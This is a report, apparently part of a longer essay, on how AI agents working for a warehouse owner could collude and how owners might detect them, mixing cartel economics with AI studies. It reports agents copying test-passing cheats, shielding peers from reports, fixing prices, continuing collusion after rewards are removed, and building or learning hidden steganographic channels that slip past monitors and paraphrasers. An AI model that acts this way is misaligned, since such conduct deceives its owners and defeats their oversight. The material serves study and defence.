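With *k* = 5, θ = 0.1 and *u* = 0.8, the factor is about 0.6 and the cheat dies out. If the problems are harder and *u* is 0.25, the factor is 2 and the cheat spreads. After an hour of the DeepMind run, 34 problems remained unsolved, so there were few new honest proofs to dilute the false ones. Hu and colleagues' estimates for the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also above 1 on hard programming tasks when the copied code came with comments justifying the cheat.

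Both studies used tasks with unusually strong rewards for cheating. Vaid's agents could not pass the faulty test honestly, while a warehouse agent can count the pallets and report what it finds. Copying also differs from coordinated deception, because these agents never had to agree on a false story. But copying could add members to a coalition without anyone inviting them.

### Which agents report a peer?

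Reporting depends heavily on the model. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested whether agents copy a peer's cheating by putting three agents in a team with a scripted fourth, again on programming tasks with a faulty test. The fourth agent was randomly assigned to say that it had cheated, to say that it had left the test failing and explain why, or to say nothing. Across seven models, 66% of agents cheated when the peer said it had cheated, 56% when it said it had left the test failing, and 63% when it said nothing. DeepSeek V4 Pro was much easier to influence, with rates of 98%, 45% and 78%, respectively.

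When the fourth agent admitted to cheating, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned it in 87–97% of their final reports to the user, compared with 0–20% for the other five models. GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the message, so its failure to report the cheating isn't evidence that it was protecting a peer. Telling agents that a human auditor reviewed the team chat barely changed the share that reported the peer (31%, compared with 29% otherwise), but it doubled the share that broke instructions by posting about their own tasks, from 3% to 6%. Most of those posts pointed out the faulty test, so the agents may have seen the auditor as someone they could report it to.

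An owner could therefore get more reports by choosing different agents than by announcing more surveillance. But a good result for one model may not hold for another version or another kind of cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 copied one type of cheat in 52–85% of submissions, while GPT-5.5 copied it in less than 1%.

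Another option is to give the job to a separate reviewer. In Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), the computer scientist Dawn Song warns that such oversight fails if the monitor protects its peer. Hu and colleagues' reviewers blocked most cheats, but they had a more ordinary weakness. Most of them let more cheats through when told that the code had passed the tests. Reviewers that caught nearly every cheat also rejected some honest work. The warehouse owner should probably hide other agents' approvals from a reviewer until it has made its own decision.

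### Rewarding the first to confess

Members of a coalition know far more about its lies than any outsider does. Competition authorities get this kind of knowledge through leniency, offering immunity to the first cartel member that confesses and supplies evidence.

Suppose each member of the warehouse coalition expects to earn another *V* from the scheme, and loses *S* if a partner confesses first. Let *q* be the chance that at least one partner will. To keep things simple, ignore the owner's own checks and assume that a member who decides to confess gets there first. Confessing then ends the scheme at no cost, so staying silent pays only if

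(1 − *q*)*V* − *qS* > 0, or *q* < *V*/(*V* + *S*).

If *V* is $5,000 and *S* is $15,000, a member should confess once *q* exceeds 25%. With three partners who decide independently, *q* reaches that level when each has about a 9% chance of confessing. Without immunity, a member who confesses is certain to lose $15,000, so it has no reason to confess. Leniency therefore gives each member a reason to confess and a reason to worry that the others will.

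Leniency also works better against bigger groups. In a coalition of seven, it is enough for each of the six partners to have a 4.7% chance of confessing. Random cross-checks, by contrast, caught a coalition of seven only half as often as a coalition of four. Copies of one model could remove this advantage. If they all reason the same way and none ever confesses, *q* is zero however many there are.

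#### Evidence from cartels

How well a leniency offer works depends on its terms. The US Department of Justice's *Detecting and Deterring Cartel Activity Through Effective Leniency Program* describes a 1978 amnesty programme that did not grant immunity automatically, even to firms that confessed before an investigation. Few firms applied, and the programme did not uncover a single international cartel. The department greatly expanded the programme in 1993, and its modern policy guarantees immunity from prosecution to the first firm to confess.

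Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, used all US cartel indictments over 20 years to test whether the new leniency policy worked. Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, and a fall in discoveries could mean either fewer cartels or worse detection, so Miller modelled how discoveries should change over time. If leniency improves detection, discoveries should jump at first, and if it also deters new cartels, they should later fall because there are fewer left to find. The data fitted this pattern, which is decent indirect evidence, though it comes from one country and one change of policy. Most US applications also seem to have come after investigators had already opened a case, so firms may have been reacting to the threat of detection as much as to distrust of their partners. In that case, leniency would depend on good records and cross-checks.

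In a laboratory experiment with people, penalties without leniency led to fewer cartels but higher prices in the cartels that did form (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2009, *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*).

#### What would immunity mean to an agent?

Immunity lets a firm keep its money, but an agent usually has no money and may not exist next week, so a promise of immunity could mean several things. During training, a reward for confessing can change the model's later behaviour. In use, an agent might respond to an offer of immunity in its instructions because it is trying to maximise its operator's profit. The operator would receive the immunity, so the offer only works if the operator wants its agents to confess, and a dishonest operator can tell them not to.

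Even agents that understand an offer may not act on it. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), pairs of agents learned to collude for a reward and mostly continued after the experimenters announced that the reward had stopped. GPT-6-Luna still colluded 59% of the time after the experimenters also removed the reward objective from its instructions. Penalties didn't reliably end the collusion either, but erasing both agents' memories ended it in every case. The calculation about *q* assumes that members respond to changed payoffs, and these agents often didn't. An owner might do better to start new agents and search the old ones' memories for evidence. Agents that collude without knowing it, such as pricing agents that drift into high prices, have nothing to confess.

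Idowu and colleagues warn that agents could take turns colluding and confessing to collect rewards. A $2,000 bounty doesn't make this profitable if the confessor's three partners then pay $5,000 each. But if the partners are disposable identities that never pay, the coalition can earn $2,000 each time a member confesses.

### Protecting the agents that report

Colluders can punish an agent that reports them, for example by refusing to trade with it or its operator, and this is easy if the owner publishes a list of accusers. The owner could instead have every agent file one sealed report a week, even if it only reads "nothing to report". The public log would hold a hash of each report, made with a random string as in the sealed answers about loading bays, and only an auditor would read the text. Other agents couldn't tell who had complained, and the owner couldn't later deny receiving a complaint.

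Hiding reporters' names isn't enough if the owner's reaction reveals who reported. Suppose only the weighbridge agent could have seen the empty lorry, and the owner audits the coalition the morning after that agent reports. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) analyses this problem. If the owner audits only after a report, the coalition can threaten to retaliate after any audit. The threat stops the weighbridge agent from reporting, so there is no audit and the coalition never has to retaliate.

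Their solution is to make an audit weaker evidence that an agent reported something. Suppose the weighbridge agent files a report in 10% of weeks. The owner audits after 60% of those reports, and also in 20% of the weeks without a report. Audits then happen in 6% + 18% = 24% of weeks, and only a quarter of them follow a report. A coalition that retaliates after every audit will usually punish an agent that kept quiet, so retaliation takes more effort and agents gain less protection by staying silent.

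The drawback is that the owner ignores 40% of reports and spends time on audits that nobody asked for. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest getting observers to complain first, then increasing enforcement without making an intervention stronger evidence that someone complained. In the warehouse, the owner could begin by auditing after 15% of reports and in 5% of other weeks, then raise both rates together to 60% and 20%. Throughout the increase, a quarter of audits would follow a report.

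We don't know how much AI agents fear retaliation. The 24 objectors in the DeepMind run had little to lose, and several protested openly. A contractor that depends on other contractors for work has more reason to be cautious and may instruct its agents to be cautious too.

### When the accusers are the liars

A coalition can also use the reporting system against honest agents. If the owner penalises any agent that three others accuse, the coalition of four can get any outsider penalised whenever it likes. But if each of the six outsiders has a 5% chance of noticing a phantom delivery, the chance that at least three notice the same one is only about 0.2%. The owner would punish honest agents far more reliably than liars by counting accusations, and should instead respond to an accusation by checking independent evidence before penalising anyone.

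The owner can discourage invented accusations by asking for a deposit. Suppose an accuser puts up $500, loses it if the check clears the accused, and earns $2,000 if the check supports the accusation. Reporting is then profitable on average for an agent that is more than 20% sure the check will support it. A false accusation with a 5% chance of being supported loses $375 on average. That would stop agents that only want the bounty, but a coalition might pay $375 to remove the weighbridge agent.

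Heavy penalties can make accusations less informative, even when the accusers are potential victims. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models an offender who, when the punishment is severe, avoids wronging several people at once because several reports would be more dangerous than one. A victim therefore has reason to think the others have nothing to report. But each potential accuser also wants to report only if the others do. As the punishment grows, people's reports depend more on what they expect others to say and less on what happened to them, until the reports carry almost no information and offences become common. One remedy in the model is a smaller punishment, so a warehouse owner who relies on agents' reports may learn more by keeping fines moderate.

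## When does a public record help colluders?

The members of a coalition have to watch each other as well as the owner. Suppose one of the four warehouse agents reports a phantom delivery, and the other three have promised to confirm it. Each confirmation is also a false claim, which costs the confirming agent $330 on average, given a 6.6% risk of exposure and a $5,000 penalty. A member would therefore do better to take its share of the money and secretly withhold its confirmation. The four will notice the missing confirmation within minutes if they can read the log, but if only the owner can read it, they have to rely on what they tell each other.

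This problem also arises in price-fixing. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, assumed that firms want to collude and asked why they often fail. He argued that the difficulty is policing the agreement, which depends on information. If one firm wins customers with secret discounts, its partners see only that their own sales have fallen, which could be bad luck.

*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares detecting cheating to judging whether a die is fair. A player who should lose 15 rounds in 50 but loses 20 may just be unlucky, since a fair die produces a result at least that bad about 8% of the time. After 400 losses in 1,000 rounds, luck is no longer a plausible explanation, but by then a cheat would have been winning for a long time.

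*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyses a cartel whose members see the market price but not each other's output. A low price could mean that a member overproduced or that demand was weak. The firms can still collude if they all compete for a while whenever the price drops below some threshold. They have to do this even when nobody has cheated, because a cartel that excused every low price would invite cheating. A reliable public record of each firm's output would spare them these price wars.

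### How quickly do colluders need to find out?

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs them $10 a unit. Buyers order 100 units a week and will pay up to $20. If both sellers charge $20, each sells 50 units and earns $500 a week. A seller that secretly charges $19 gets all 100 orders and earns $900. Orders are irregular enough that the other seller can't tell why it has lost them. Once it finds out about the lower price, both sellers cut their prices to $10 and earn nothing from then on.

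Let γ again be the value of a payoff one round later relative to the same payoff now, and suppose γ = 0.8. Colluding forever is then worth $500/(1 − 0.8) = $2,500. The value of undercutting depends on how long it stays secret.

| Weeks before the other seller finds out | Value of undercutting | Does it pay? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $900 | No |
| 2 | $1,620 | No |
| 3 | $2,196 | No |
| 4 | $2,657 | Yes |
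| 5 | $3,025 | Yes |

If *m* is a seller's weekly profit from colluding, *u* is its weekly profit from undercutting and *L* is the number of weeks before discovery, collusion can last only if

*m* ≥ *u*(1 − γ^*L*).

A public price list that everyone reads weekly reduces *L* to 1. It also lets larger groups collude. With more sellers, each gets a smaller share of the $1,000 weekly profit, while a seller that undercuts still gets $900. At most two sellers can sustain the agreement if discovery takes three weeks, compared with five if it takes one week.

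### When does more information break a cartel?

Some cartels have deliberately limited what their members could learn about each other. In Italy, firms fixing the market for isostatic graphite passed a calculator around the table. Each firm secretly added its own sales, so everyone saw only the total. A European cartel in copper plumbing tubes started with a spreadsheet of each producer's deliveries, but in 1998 switched to a statistical bureau that returned only combined figures. Both cartels were already plainly illegal, so the firms probably weren't hiding individual figures to stay within the law.

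Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) argue in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* that better information helps a cartel detect cheating and match its prices to demand. But it also helps each member choose the most profitable moment to cheat.

Suppose two firms have agreed to stay out of each other's regions. Raiding the other region earns $800 in a busy month and $200 in a quiet one, and the two are equally common. A raid also ends the agreement, which costs the raider $600 in future profits. Without information about the other region, a firm expects to earn $500 from a raid, so it stays out. Now suppose a public record reveals last month's sales, and a busy month follows a busy month 90% of the time. The firm can wait for a busy month and raid in the next one, when it expects to earn $740, more than the $600 it would lose. The victim would notice the raid with or without the record, because it loses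 customers that nobody else was supposed to serve. The record therefore makes cheating more profitable without making it easier to detect.

Sugaya and Wolitzky give conditions for each result:

- **More information never reduces a cartel's best possible profit** if the firms can all see demand and costs, receive the same public signals about each other's behaviour, and base their decisions only on those signals. This is a version of the conventional view that goes back to Stigler.
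- **More information makes collusion harder to sustain** if the firms have divided the market, each can always tell when another enters its part, and each can set its own best price without knowing about the other parts. The main version of the proof also assumes that firms can see each other's costs.

Many markets fall in between. In one example, a raid can go unnoticed, and the cartel does best with a moderate amount of information. The best amount is smaller when demand changes slowly, because past sales then better predict when a raid will be profitable. In MIT News (2018), Wolitzky says it would be nice to have a thorough account of when information helps cartels and when it hurts them.

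The evidence from real cartels is suggestive at best. Three of the four cartels that relied heavily on combined figures had also divided the market, compared with ten of 20 others. Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that this difference isn't statistically significant, and that firms might be more willing to share their figures if partners can't see each firm's numbers.

The most important question for the warehouse owner is whether the colluders could detect a betrayal without the record. Contractors that have each claimed one warehouse will notice an intruder without it. The four agents that invent deliveries are in the position Stigler described, because without the log they can't see who kept the promise to confirm them.

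### What happened when governments published prices?

In October 1993 Denmark's competition authority decided to publish the prices customers paid for ready-mixed concrete. Producers gave large confidential discounts off their list prices, and the authority hoped that builders would shop around if they knew about them. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, examined the published prices from 18 production sites in three regions. Average prices for the two reported grades rose by 15–20% within a year, while general inflation was 1–2%. At four plants around Aarhus, prices had varied by up to 30% around the mean, but the variation shrank to about 2–4% as the biggest discounts disappeared.

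The study has no control group, and the authority refused to share its data from before January 1994. Still, Albaek and colleagues make a good case against the other obvious explanations for the price rise. Construction was recovering, but concrete production was still below its 1991 level, the plants probably had spare capacity, and cement had become cheaper. Prices also rose less in Copenhagen, where the authority covered only half the plants, and in northern Jutland, where plants were too far apart to compete closely. The authority officially ended publication in December 1996.

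Albaek and colleagues also consider why the producers hadn't just exchanged prices through their trade association. One likely reason is that a firm giving secret discounts would also have misreported its prices. The authority took its figures from invoices, so rivals could trust them. A tamper-evident log could similarly help colluding agents by giving them a more reliable account of each other's behaviour than they could produce themselves.

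The evidence from Chile is stronger because some areas started publishing before others. In 2012 the government began to require petrol stations to post their prices on a public website within 15 minutes of changing them at the pump. The requirement covered the Santiago region from March and the whole country by July. Luco (2019), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, compared stations in areas that were already covered with stations in areas that weren't, and found that margins rose by 9% on average. The estimate was almost the same without the data from after August 2012, when no uncovered areas were left for comparison.

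The effect varied with local income, with margins rising by about 12% in the poorest areas and falling by about 4% in the richest. Luco attributes this difference to how actively drivers looked for cheap petrol, which he measured by counting nearby searches on a smartphone app. Stations could monitor each other everywhere, but where many drivers also compared prices, a station had more to gain from undercutting its rivals. This explanation is less certain than the average effect, because drivers were not randomly assigned to search, and some of the searches may have come from station managers.

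In Israel, publication lowered prices. Since May 2015, supermarket chains have had to put the price of every item in every shop online and update it within an hour of a change. Ater and Rigbi (2023), in *Price Transparency, Media, and Informative Advertising*, report a significant fall in prices. In a 2019 version of the paper, Ater and Rigbi put it at 4–5% relative to comparison groups. They followed 69 products in 61 shops belonging to five chains, and compared them with four groups of products that the law didn't affect:

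- the same products in the chains' online shops, where prices were already public
- other products in the same supermarkets, whose prices a consumer organisation already published
- similar products in a chain of drugstores, which were exempt from the law
- similar products in small grocery shops, which were also exempt

Each comparison has weaknesses, but all four gave consistent results.

The chief executives of two chains had warned that the law would help supermarkets coordinate their prices. Shoppers rarely used the price comparison websites, but journalists used the data for surveys covering hundreds of items, and discount chains quoted the surveys in their advertising. Publishing the data therefore helped the cheapest chains win customers.

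The three studies suggest that publishing prices lowers them when customers learn about and act on the information, and raises them when mainly competitors do. But the studies can't rule out other differences between the markets. Supermarkets advertise heavily and sell thousands of products, which may make it harder for them to agree on prices than for petrol stations or concrete plants.

Colluders may also need time to learn how to use a record. Luco mentions that petrol stations in Perth, Australia, took twelve years to learn to coordinate effectively through a scheme that required them to announce the next day's prices. AI agents might learn much faster.

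### What can agents do with a list of prices?

In Anthropic's pricing game, between three and eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one warned in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When they could not communicate directly, they still matched prices to the penny through the public listings board.

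Anthropic describes both outcomes as collusion, but the second is hard to judge because the publication doesn't report the price levels. Sellers with identical costs would also match to the penny if they competed down to the wholesale price of 10. Anthropic also doesn't name the models, say how many times it ran the game, or compare the results with human sellers.

The publication also doesn't describe a version in which the agents couldn't see each other's prices, so the pricing game adds little evidence that a public list caused the collusion. The board may have helped the agents match prices, or copies of one model may have chosen the same price independently. Anthropic's interpretation is still plausible, because Fish and colleagues' agents, which could see each other's prices but not talk, settled on prices above the competitive level.

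A public channel may also help coalitions form. In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) found that some agents can recognise willing partners on such a channel.

### Can a record inform auditors more than colluders?

An owner can limit what colluders learn from a record by releasing entries late, publishing only totals, letting only auditors read it, or sealing entries. All four also make it harder for honest outsiders to check claims.

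| Design | What colluders lose | What it costs in public checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delayed release | Prompt news that a partner has cheated | Outsiders can't dispute a claim until the evidence is old |
| Totals only | A view of what each partner did | Outsiders may see that a total is wrong, but not whose claim is false |
| Auditor-only access | Direct access to each other's entries | Outsiders can't compare entries, so a lie survives if the auditors miss it |
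| Sealed entries | The chance to copy or react before the entries are opened | Until then, outsiders can check only that an entry exists and hasn't changed |

#### Delayed release

In the game with two sellers, collusion breaks down if it takes four weeks to discover undercutting. But that result depends on the sellers being impatient. If the discount factor γ is 0.98 instead of 0.8, they can keep colluding even with a delay of 40 weeks. In Denmark, the authority typically published prices three months late, and prices still rose.

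A delay long enough to disrupt patient colluders may therefore be too long for the warehouse owner. By the time the haulage company reads that one of its lorries supposedly arrived, the camera footage may be gone and the contractor may have closed. Publishing signed tree heads immediately would at least let readers detect entries that were changed before release.

Delay can even help colluders. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite a result by Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce in which late information makes cooperation easier because players have fewer chances to cheat at a good moment.

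#### Totals only

Suppose the owner publishes that 440 pallets arrived, none were shipped, and 400 are in stock. Anyone can see that 40 are missing, but they need the individual entries to find the false claim.

Totals also reveal more about each member of a small group. If there are only two sellers, each can subtract its own sales from the total to find the other's. *Information exchange in cartels* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) mentions that Japan's competition authority refused to let titanium sponge producers exchange even totals for this reason. Similarly, a coalition whose members share their figures with each other can subtract them from the total to find a lone outsider's.

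The graphite and copper-tube cartels chose to share only totals among their members. If contractors have already divided up the warehouses, publishing totals may give them the information they want without revealing when raiding another's warehouses would be profitable.

#### Auditor-only access

There is little direct evidence on the seemingly obvious solution of showing the record to auditors but not to colluders. The authority last published Danish concrete prices in April 1996, but continued to collect figures from the two largest producers without releasing them. Prices after that date would have been a useful test, but Albaek and colleagues don't report them.

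Restricting only some competitors' access to a record can backfire. In *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023) studied petrol retailers after an antitrust settlement cut off one firm's access to detailed, frequent data on rivals' prices, and found that competition weakened. They argue that a firm that can't see its rivals' prices can't respond to every change, which effectively commits it to its own price. An owner who hides the record from a contractor they suspect but leaves it open to the others could therefore end up paying higher prices.

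The party that runs a private record also needs to be independent. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) models an intermediary, such as a pricing algorithm, that sees market conditions and releases information selectively to maximise the firms' collusive profit. Its best policy is to reveal the level of demand up to some threshold, but not exactly how far demand exceeds it. This keeps firms from recognising when cheating would be most profitable. A log operator that worked for the contractors could likewise release information from the warehouse record selectively to help them collude.

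Even an independent auditor might not read the record. Cloudflare missed the false certificates for its own address, and outsiders could find them only because the logs were public. As a compromise, each agent could read only the entries about events it took part in. The weighbridge agent could then dispute a record of a delivery that never arrived at its gate, without seeing what every contractor charges.

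#### Sealed entries

Sealing entries until a deadline, as when agents commit to their answers before revealing them, stops partners from copying each other, but it can also protect a cartel. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, by Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, describes bidders who had agreed on who would win each auction. When the group worried about defection, it kept the winning bid secret from the members that were supposed to lose. A member that wanted to cheat then didn't know how low to bid, so it could break the agreement and still lose the auction.

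Sealing also doesn't stop a colluder from proving its loyalty to its partners. If an agent chose the random string in its hash, it can privately show them the string and its answer, and they can check both against the public log. The owner can prevent this by having the recorder choose the string and keep it from the agent, but then an honest agent can't prove it if the recorder changes its answer.

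#### Different rules for different facts

The owner can treat parts of the record differently. To dispute a phantom delivery, outsiders need to know quickly when and where it supposedly arrived and how many pallets it contained, but not what the contractor charged or which agents confirmed it. The owner could publish the delivery details immediately and let only auditors see the prices and agents' names.

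Even the number of confirmations could help the coalition. If the public entry listed two instead of the promised three, the four agents would know that somebody had backed out, but would find it harder to work out whom to punish.

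## Can agents coordinate without the record showing it?

Hiding the confirmations from the coalition only works if its members can't tell each other what they did. A member could hide a message in an ordinary delivery report, which the owner would store without noticing anything odd. It could also use a channel that the owner doesn't record, as OpenAI's agents did with their message board in July 2026. The four may not even need to communicate, because agents that reason alike often make the same choice.

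Agents could coordinate in three ways that a public record might not reveal. They could hide messages in the record, where perhaps nobody would recognise them. They could talk privately, in which case the record would contain the effects of the conversation but not the conversation itself. They could also coordinate without exchanging any messages, simply because they think alike.

Independent evidence can expose a lie even if the agents coordinated it in secret. A weighbridge reading of an empty lorry contradicts a report of a delivery that never happened, however the four agents arranged the story. But hidden coordination undermines defences that rely on keeping the liars apart, such as sealed answers to a surprise question, and the agents need to exchange very little information to do this. Agreeing on one of six loading bays takes only about 2.6 bits (log₂ 6), where one bit is the answer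 to a yes-or-no question.

### How well can anyone hide a message?

Steganography means hiding a message in content that looks ordinary, so that observers don't know a message exists. In the standard example, two prisoners plan an escape by letter. A warden reads every letter and will move them to a stricter prison at the first sign of a secret. Obvious code would give them away, so each letter has to look ordinary.

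Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's job as a statistical test. Let *o*(*x*) be the probability that an innocent sender writes the text *x*, and *h*(*x*) the probability that a sender with something to hide writes it. The relative entropy between the two is

*R* = Σ *o*(*x*) × log₂(*o*(*x*)/*h*(*x*)),

added up over all possible texts. *R* is zero if the two kinds of text are equally likely in every case, and it grows as they diverge. Cachin showed that *R* limits every possible detector. For example, a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner will miss a hidden message with a probability of at least 2^(−*R*).

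Suppose an honest warehouse agent has two equally good ways to word a report and uses each half the time, while a colluding agent uses the first 60% of the time. Then

*R* = 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.029.

An auditor who never accuses an honest agent can catch the colluder at most 2% of the time from one report. If the reports are independent, their relative entropies add, so after 100 reports the total is 2.9 and the limit rises to 87%. A long record therefore helps against a colluder whose writing differs slightly from an honest agent's. But if *R* is zero for each report, the total stays zero after any number of reports, and nobody can do better than guessing by reading the text.

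Reaching zero is hard. In Cachin's model, the prisoners share a secret key that the warden doesn't have. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) found that they don't need a key if the hidden data already looks like random noise. Cachin's simplest constructions also require the sender to know exactly how likely each ordinary text is. A language model comes closer to meeting this requirement than a person does, since its own output can define what ordinary text looks like. Cachin gives another construction without this requirement, but it works only if ordinary text is a series of independent events, which English prose is not.

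Cachin also warned that the mathematical results are only as reliable as their model of ordinary text. A message that looks like random digits is perfectly hidden among random digits, but no warden would let prisoners send random digits.

The warden in this model only reads the letters. In 2002, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn studied wardens who have limited computing power but can also alter the letters. They proved that hidden messages can survive this too if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Most modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

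### From GPT-4 to current models

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "secret collusion" for AI agents that collude through hidden channels that look innocent. Motwani and colleagues argue that this might happen even if the agents have no intention to deceive. If agents score better by colluding and lose points only when somebody notices, hidden collusion scores higher than either honesty or open collusion. A warehouse owner who raises the fine for collusion without getting better at spotting it may therefore be rewarding agents for hiding it.

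The models that Motwani and colleagues tested weren't very good at coordinating secretly. Pairs of GPT-4 agents got a hidden message past an overseer about 26% of the time, and GPT-4 could not carry out proper encryption without tools. The researchers concluded that monitoring and standard security would probably contain the risk for now, but that models' abilities were rising quickly.

By 2026, tools had removed much of the technical difficulty of hidden communication. In *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to build a hidden channel that a monitor reading only the messages could not detect. When it could run code, the model succeeded in every set-up except one, in which the researchers had planted the request inside a research paper. They ran very few tests because each took a long time, and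 they had told the model what to build.

Agreeing on a method was harder. The researchers asked agents separately to plan a channel for a partner they couldn't contact, and collected 100 plans from each model under each set of conditions. The plans often took the same general approach, but when the channel had to be undetectable, no two matched in every detail that both sides would need. The agents had no tools, and a larger sample might contain a match, but the result suggests that agents with no prior contact would struggle to set up such a channel. It applies less to the warehouse, where contractors can agree on everything before the first delivery.

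Agents can also work out a private code as they go. In *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents responded to a simulated security incident. The sender knew which of four connections was malicious and was told to keep this confidential. It wrote a summary of a public report. A monitor read each summary and blocked anything that seemed to disclose the secret. The receiver then chose a connection to block. Both agents learned whether the choice was right, and the pair scored when it was. Nobody gave the agents a code or an example of one.

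Each sender played ten games of 60 rounds, always with GPT-5.6 Sol as the receiver. The table gives the results of checks after the last round, on which guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Sender | Receiver identifies the secret | Summaries that reach the receiver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 94% |
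| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 10% |

Sonnet's figure is so far below chance because a blocked summary counted as a failure. Most of Luna's summaries were not blocked, but the receiver learned nothing from them. Opus set up a working channel in three of its ten games.

The receiver had learned how its partner wrote. When Dineen and colleagues erased its memory of earlier rounds, it got the right answer from the same Sol summaries only 26% of the time. The monitor also lacked this memory, because it judged each summary alone. An auditor with a shared record could do better by comparing all of a pair's messages with the facts that came out later. In a simpler version of the game, the researchers fitted a decoding rule to messages from the end of play and the true secrets. The rule recovered more from fourth-round messages than the receiver had at the time. So a stored record might expose a channel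 afterwards, at least to an auditor who can guess what the agents were telling each other.

### Rewriting entries or replacing them with forms

If a message depends on the exact wording, the owner can have a separate model paraphrase each entry before other agents read it. Dineen and colleagues tried this on the channels the Sol pairs had already established, and the receiver's success fell from 98.8% to 45%. But in three fresh games with paraphrasing from the first round, the agents learned to communicate through the paraphraser. Their final success rates were 75%, 87.5% and 87.5%, compared with 100% in matched games without paraphrasing. A test on an existing channel can therefore make paraphrasing look much more effective than it is.

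The agents could adapt because paraphrasing changes the words but is supposed to keep the meaning. Motwani and colleagues pointed out that an agent that can choose the content of its messages, as well as the wording, can signal through the content.

Paraphrasing also damaged the content. Only 28 of the 160 rewritten summaries were based on a message that the public report supported and also preserved that message's facts. One kind of error changed a statement that logs were available into a statement that somebody was reviewing them. Such mistakes would attribute false claims to honest agents in a record meant to catch false claims. The warehouse owner could keep the original entries for auditors and show other agents only the paraphrases, but those agents would then be working from less reliable information.

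*AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that runs AI agents, restricts sensitive outputs to templates and fixed lists of options, which leave agents less room to hide messages. It also sends requests in timed batches and pads them to standard sizes, because agents could otherwise signal through their timing or length. The designers accept that some signalling will remain possible, and aim to make it too slow to be of much use.

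How much agents can secretly communicate through the record depends on how many entries it would accept. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) shows that if an agent can freely choose among *M* valid contents, its choice can carry log₂ *M* bits. If there are four acceptable ways to fill in a delivery form, each form can carry two bits, so two forms can identify one of 16 loading bays. To prevent this, the system has to choose among the valid contents itself, for instance with a public random number.

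Tailor built a checker that rejects any message that breaks such rules. Under the strictest settings, software that tried to recover hidden information from the accepted messages did no better than guessing. Planning and tool-use tasks, which leave agents more options, leaked more. The strict version took a median of 27.5 seconds per message, which is tolerable for a delivery report but too slow for agents that exchange hundreds of messages an hour.

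Forms also make the warehouse's entries easy to compare. But an honest agent still needs somewhere to report anything the form doesn't cover, such as a smell of smoke in bay 4, and a box for free text would again let agents coordinate without the record showing it.

### Comparing behaviour across agents

An owner who can't recognise hidden messages may still notice that some agents act together suspiciously often. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, designed a detector for this that works without access to the agents' models. It combines several tests:

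- whether agents' outputs predict outcomes that they shouldn't be able to predict, such as which supplier will win the next auction
- whether results depend on which agents are involved, when the names should make no difference
- whether wording, timing or the use of tools differs from that of honest agents

The test on names works by shuffling them. Ten warehouse agents can form 210 groups of four. If names made no difference, a group the owner already suspected would have a 1 in 210 chance of being the one whose members confirm each other most often. An owner with no suspects will always find some group at the top, so they need to compare its score with the top scores from many random shuffles. Even then, four honest agents at the same bay will confirm each other more than most because they see the same lorries.

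Nobody knows yet how well the detector works, because the paper's reported results are placeholders for experiments that Ghanem had not yet run. The mathematical limit is more useful. If *R* is the relative entropy between honest and colluding behaviour, this time in natural logarithms, a detector's success rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most √(*R*/2). When *R* is 0.005, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can catch at most 6% of colluders. If the record covers only half of the colluders' messages, the limit falls to about 4.5%.

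Colluders can spread a message over several sessions so that they deviate only slightly in each. A detector that starts over every session never gathers enough evidence. Ghanem suggests linking the sessions through stable identities, which is another reason to stop contractors from renaming their agents.

### When the conversation happens elsewhere

Agents with a private channel don't have to hide anything in the record. Their public actions may still reveal that they are coordinating, and *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) measured how often this happens.

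The simulated committees had three to eight agents, all running on Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model. Each committee discussed a case in public for four rounds and then voted between two options, one of which the evidence supported. In 1,000 of the simulations, some members received secret instructions to steer the committee towards the other option without anyone noticing. When a committee had at least two such members, they could also talk to each other privately.

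In 57% of these attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the target option before the vote. The figure was 52% in a second task, where a board of agents reviewed changes to software. To find out what a careful reader could have noticed, Mohsin and Rahman had a language model label which option each message argued for, then trained a classifier on every member's position in every round. With false alarms limited to 1%, the classifier caught 5% of the attempts in committees and 36% in code review.

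Those figures are bleak, but colluders who kept quiet mostly failed. Silent attempts made up only 19% of the successful ones, which implies a success rate of about 14% for silent attempts and 78% for the rest. To change a group's decision, someone usually has to argue for it where others can see.

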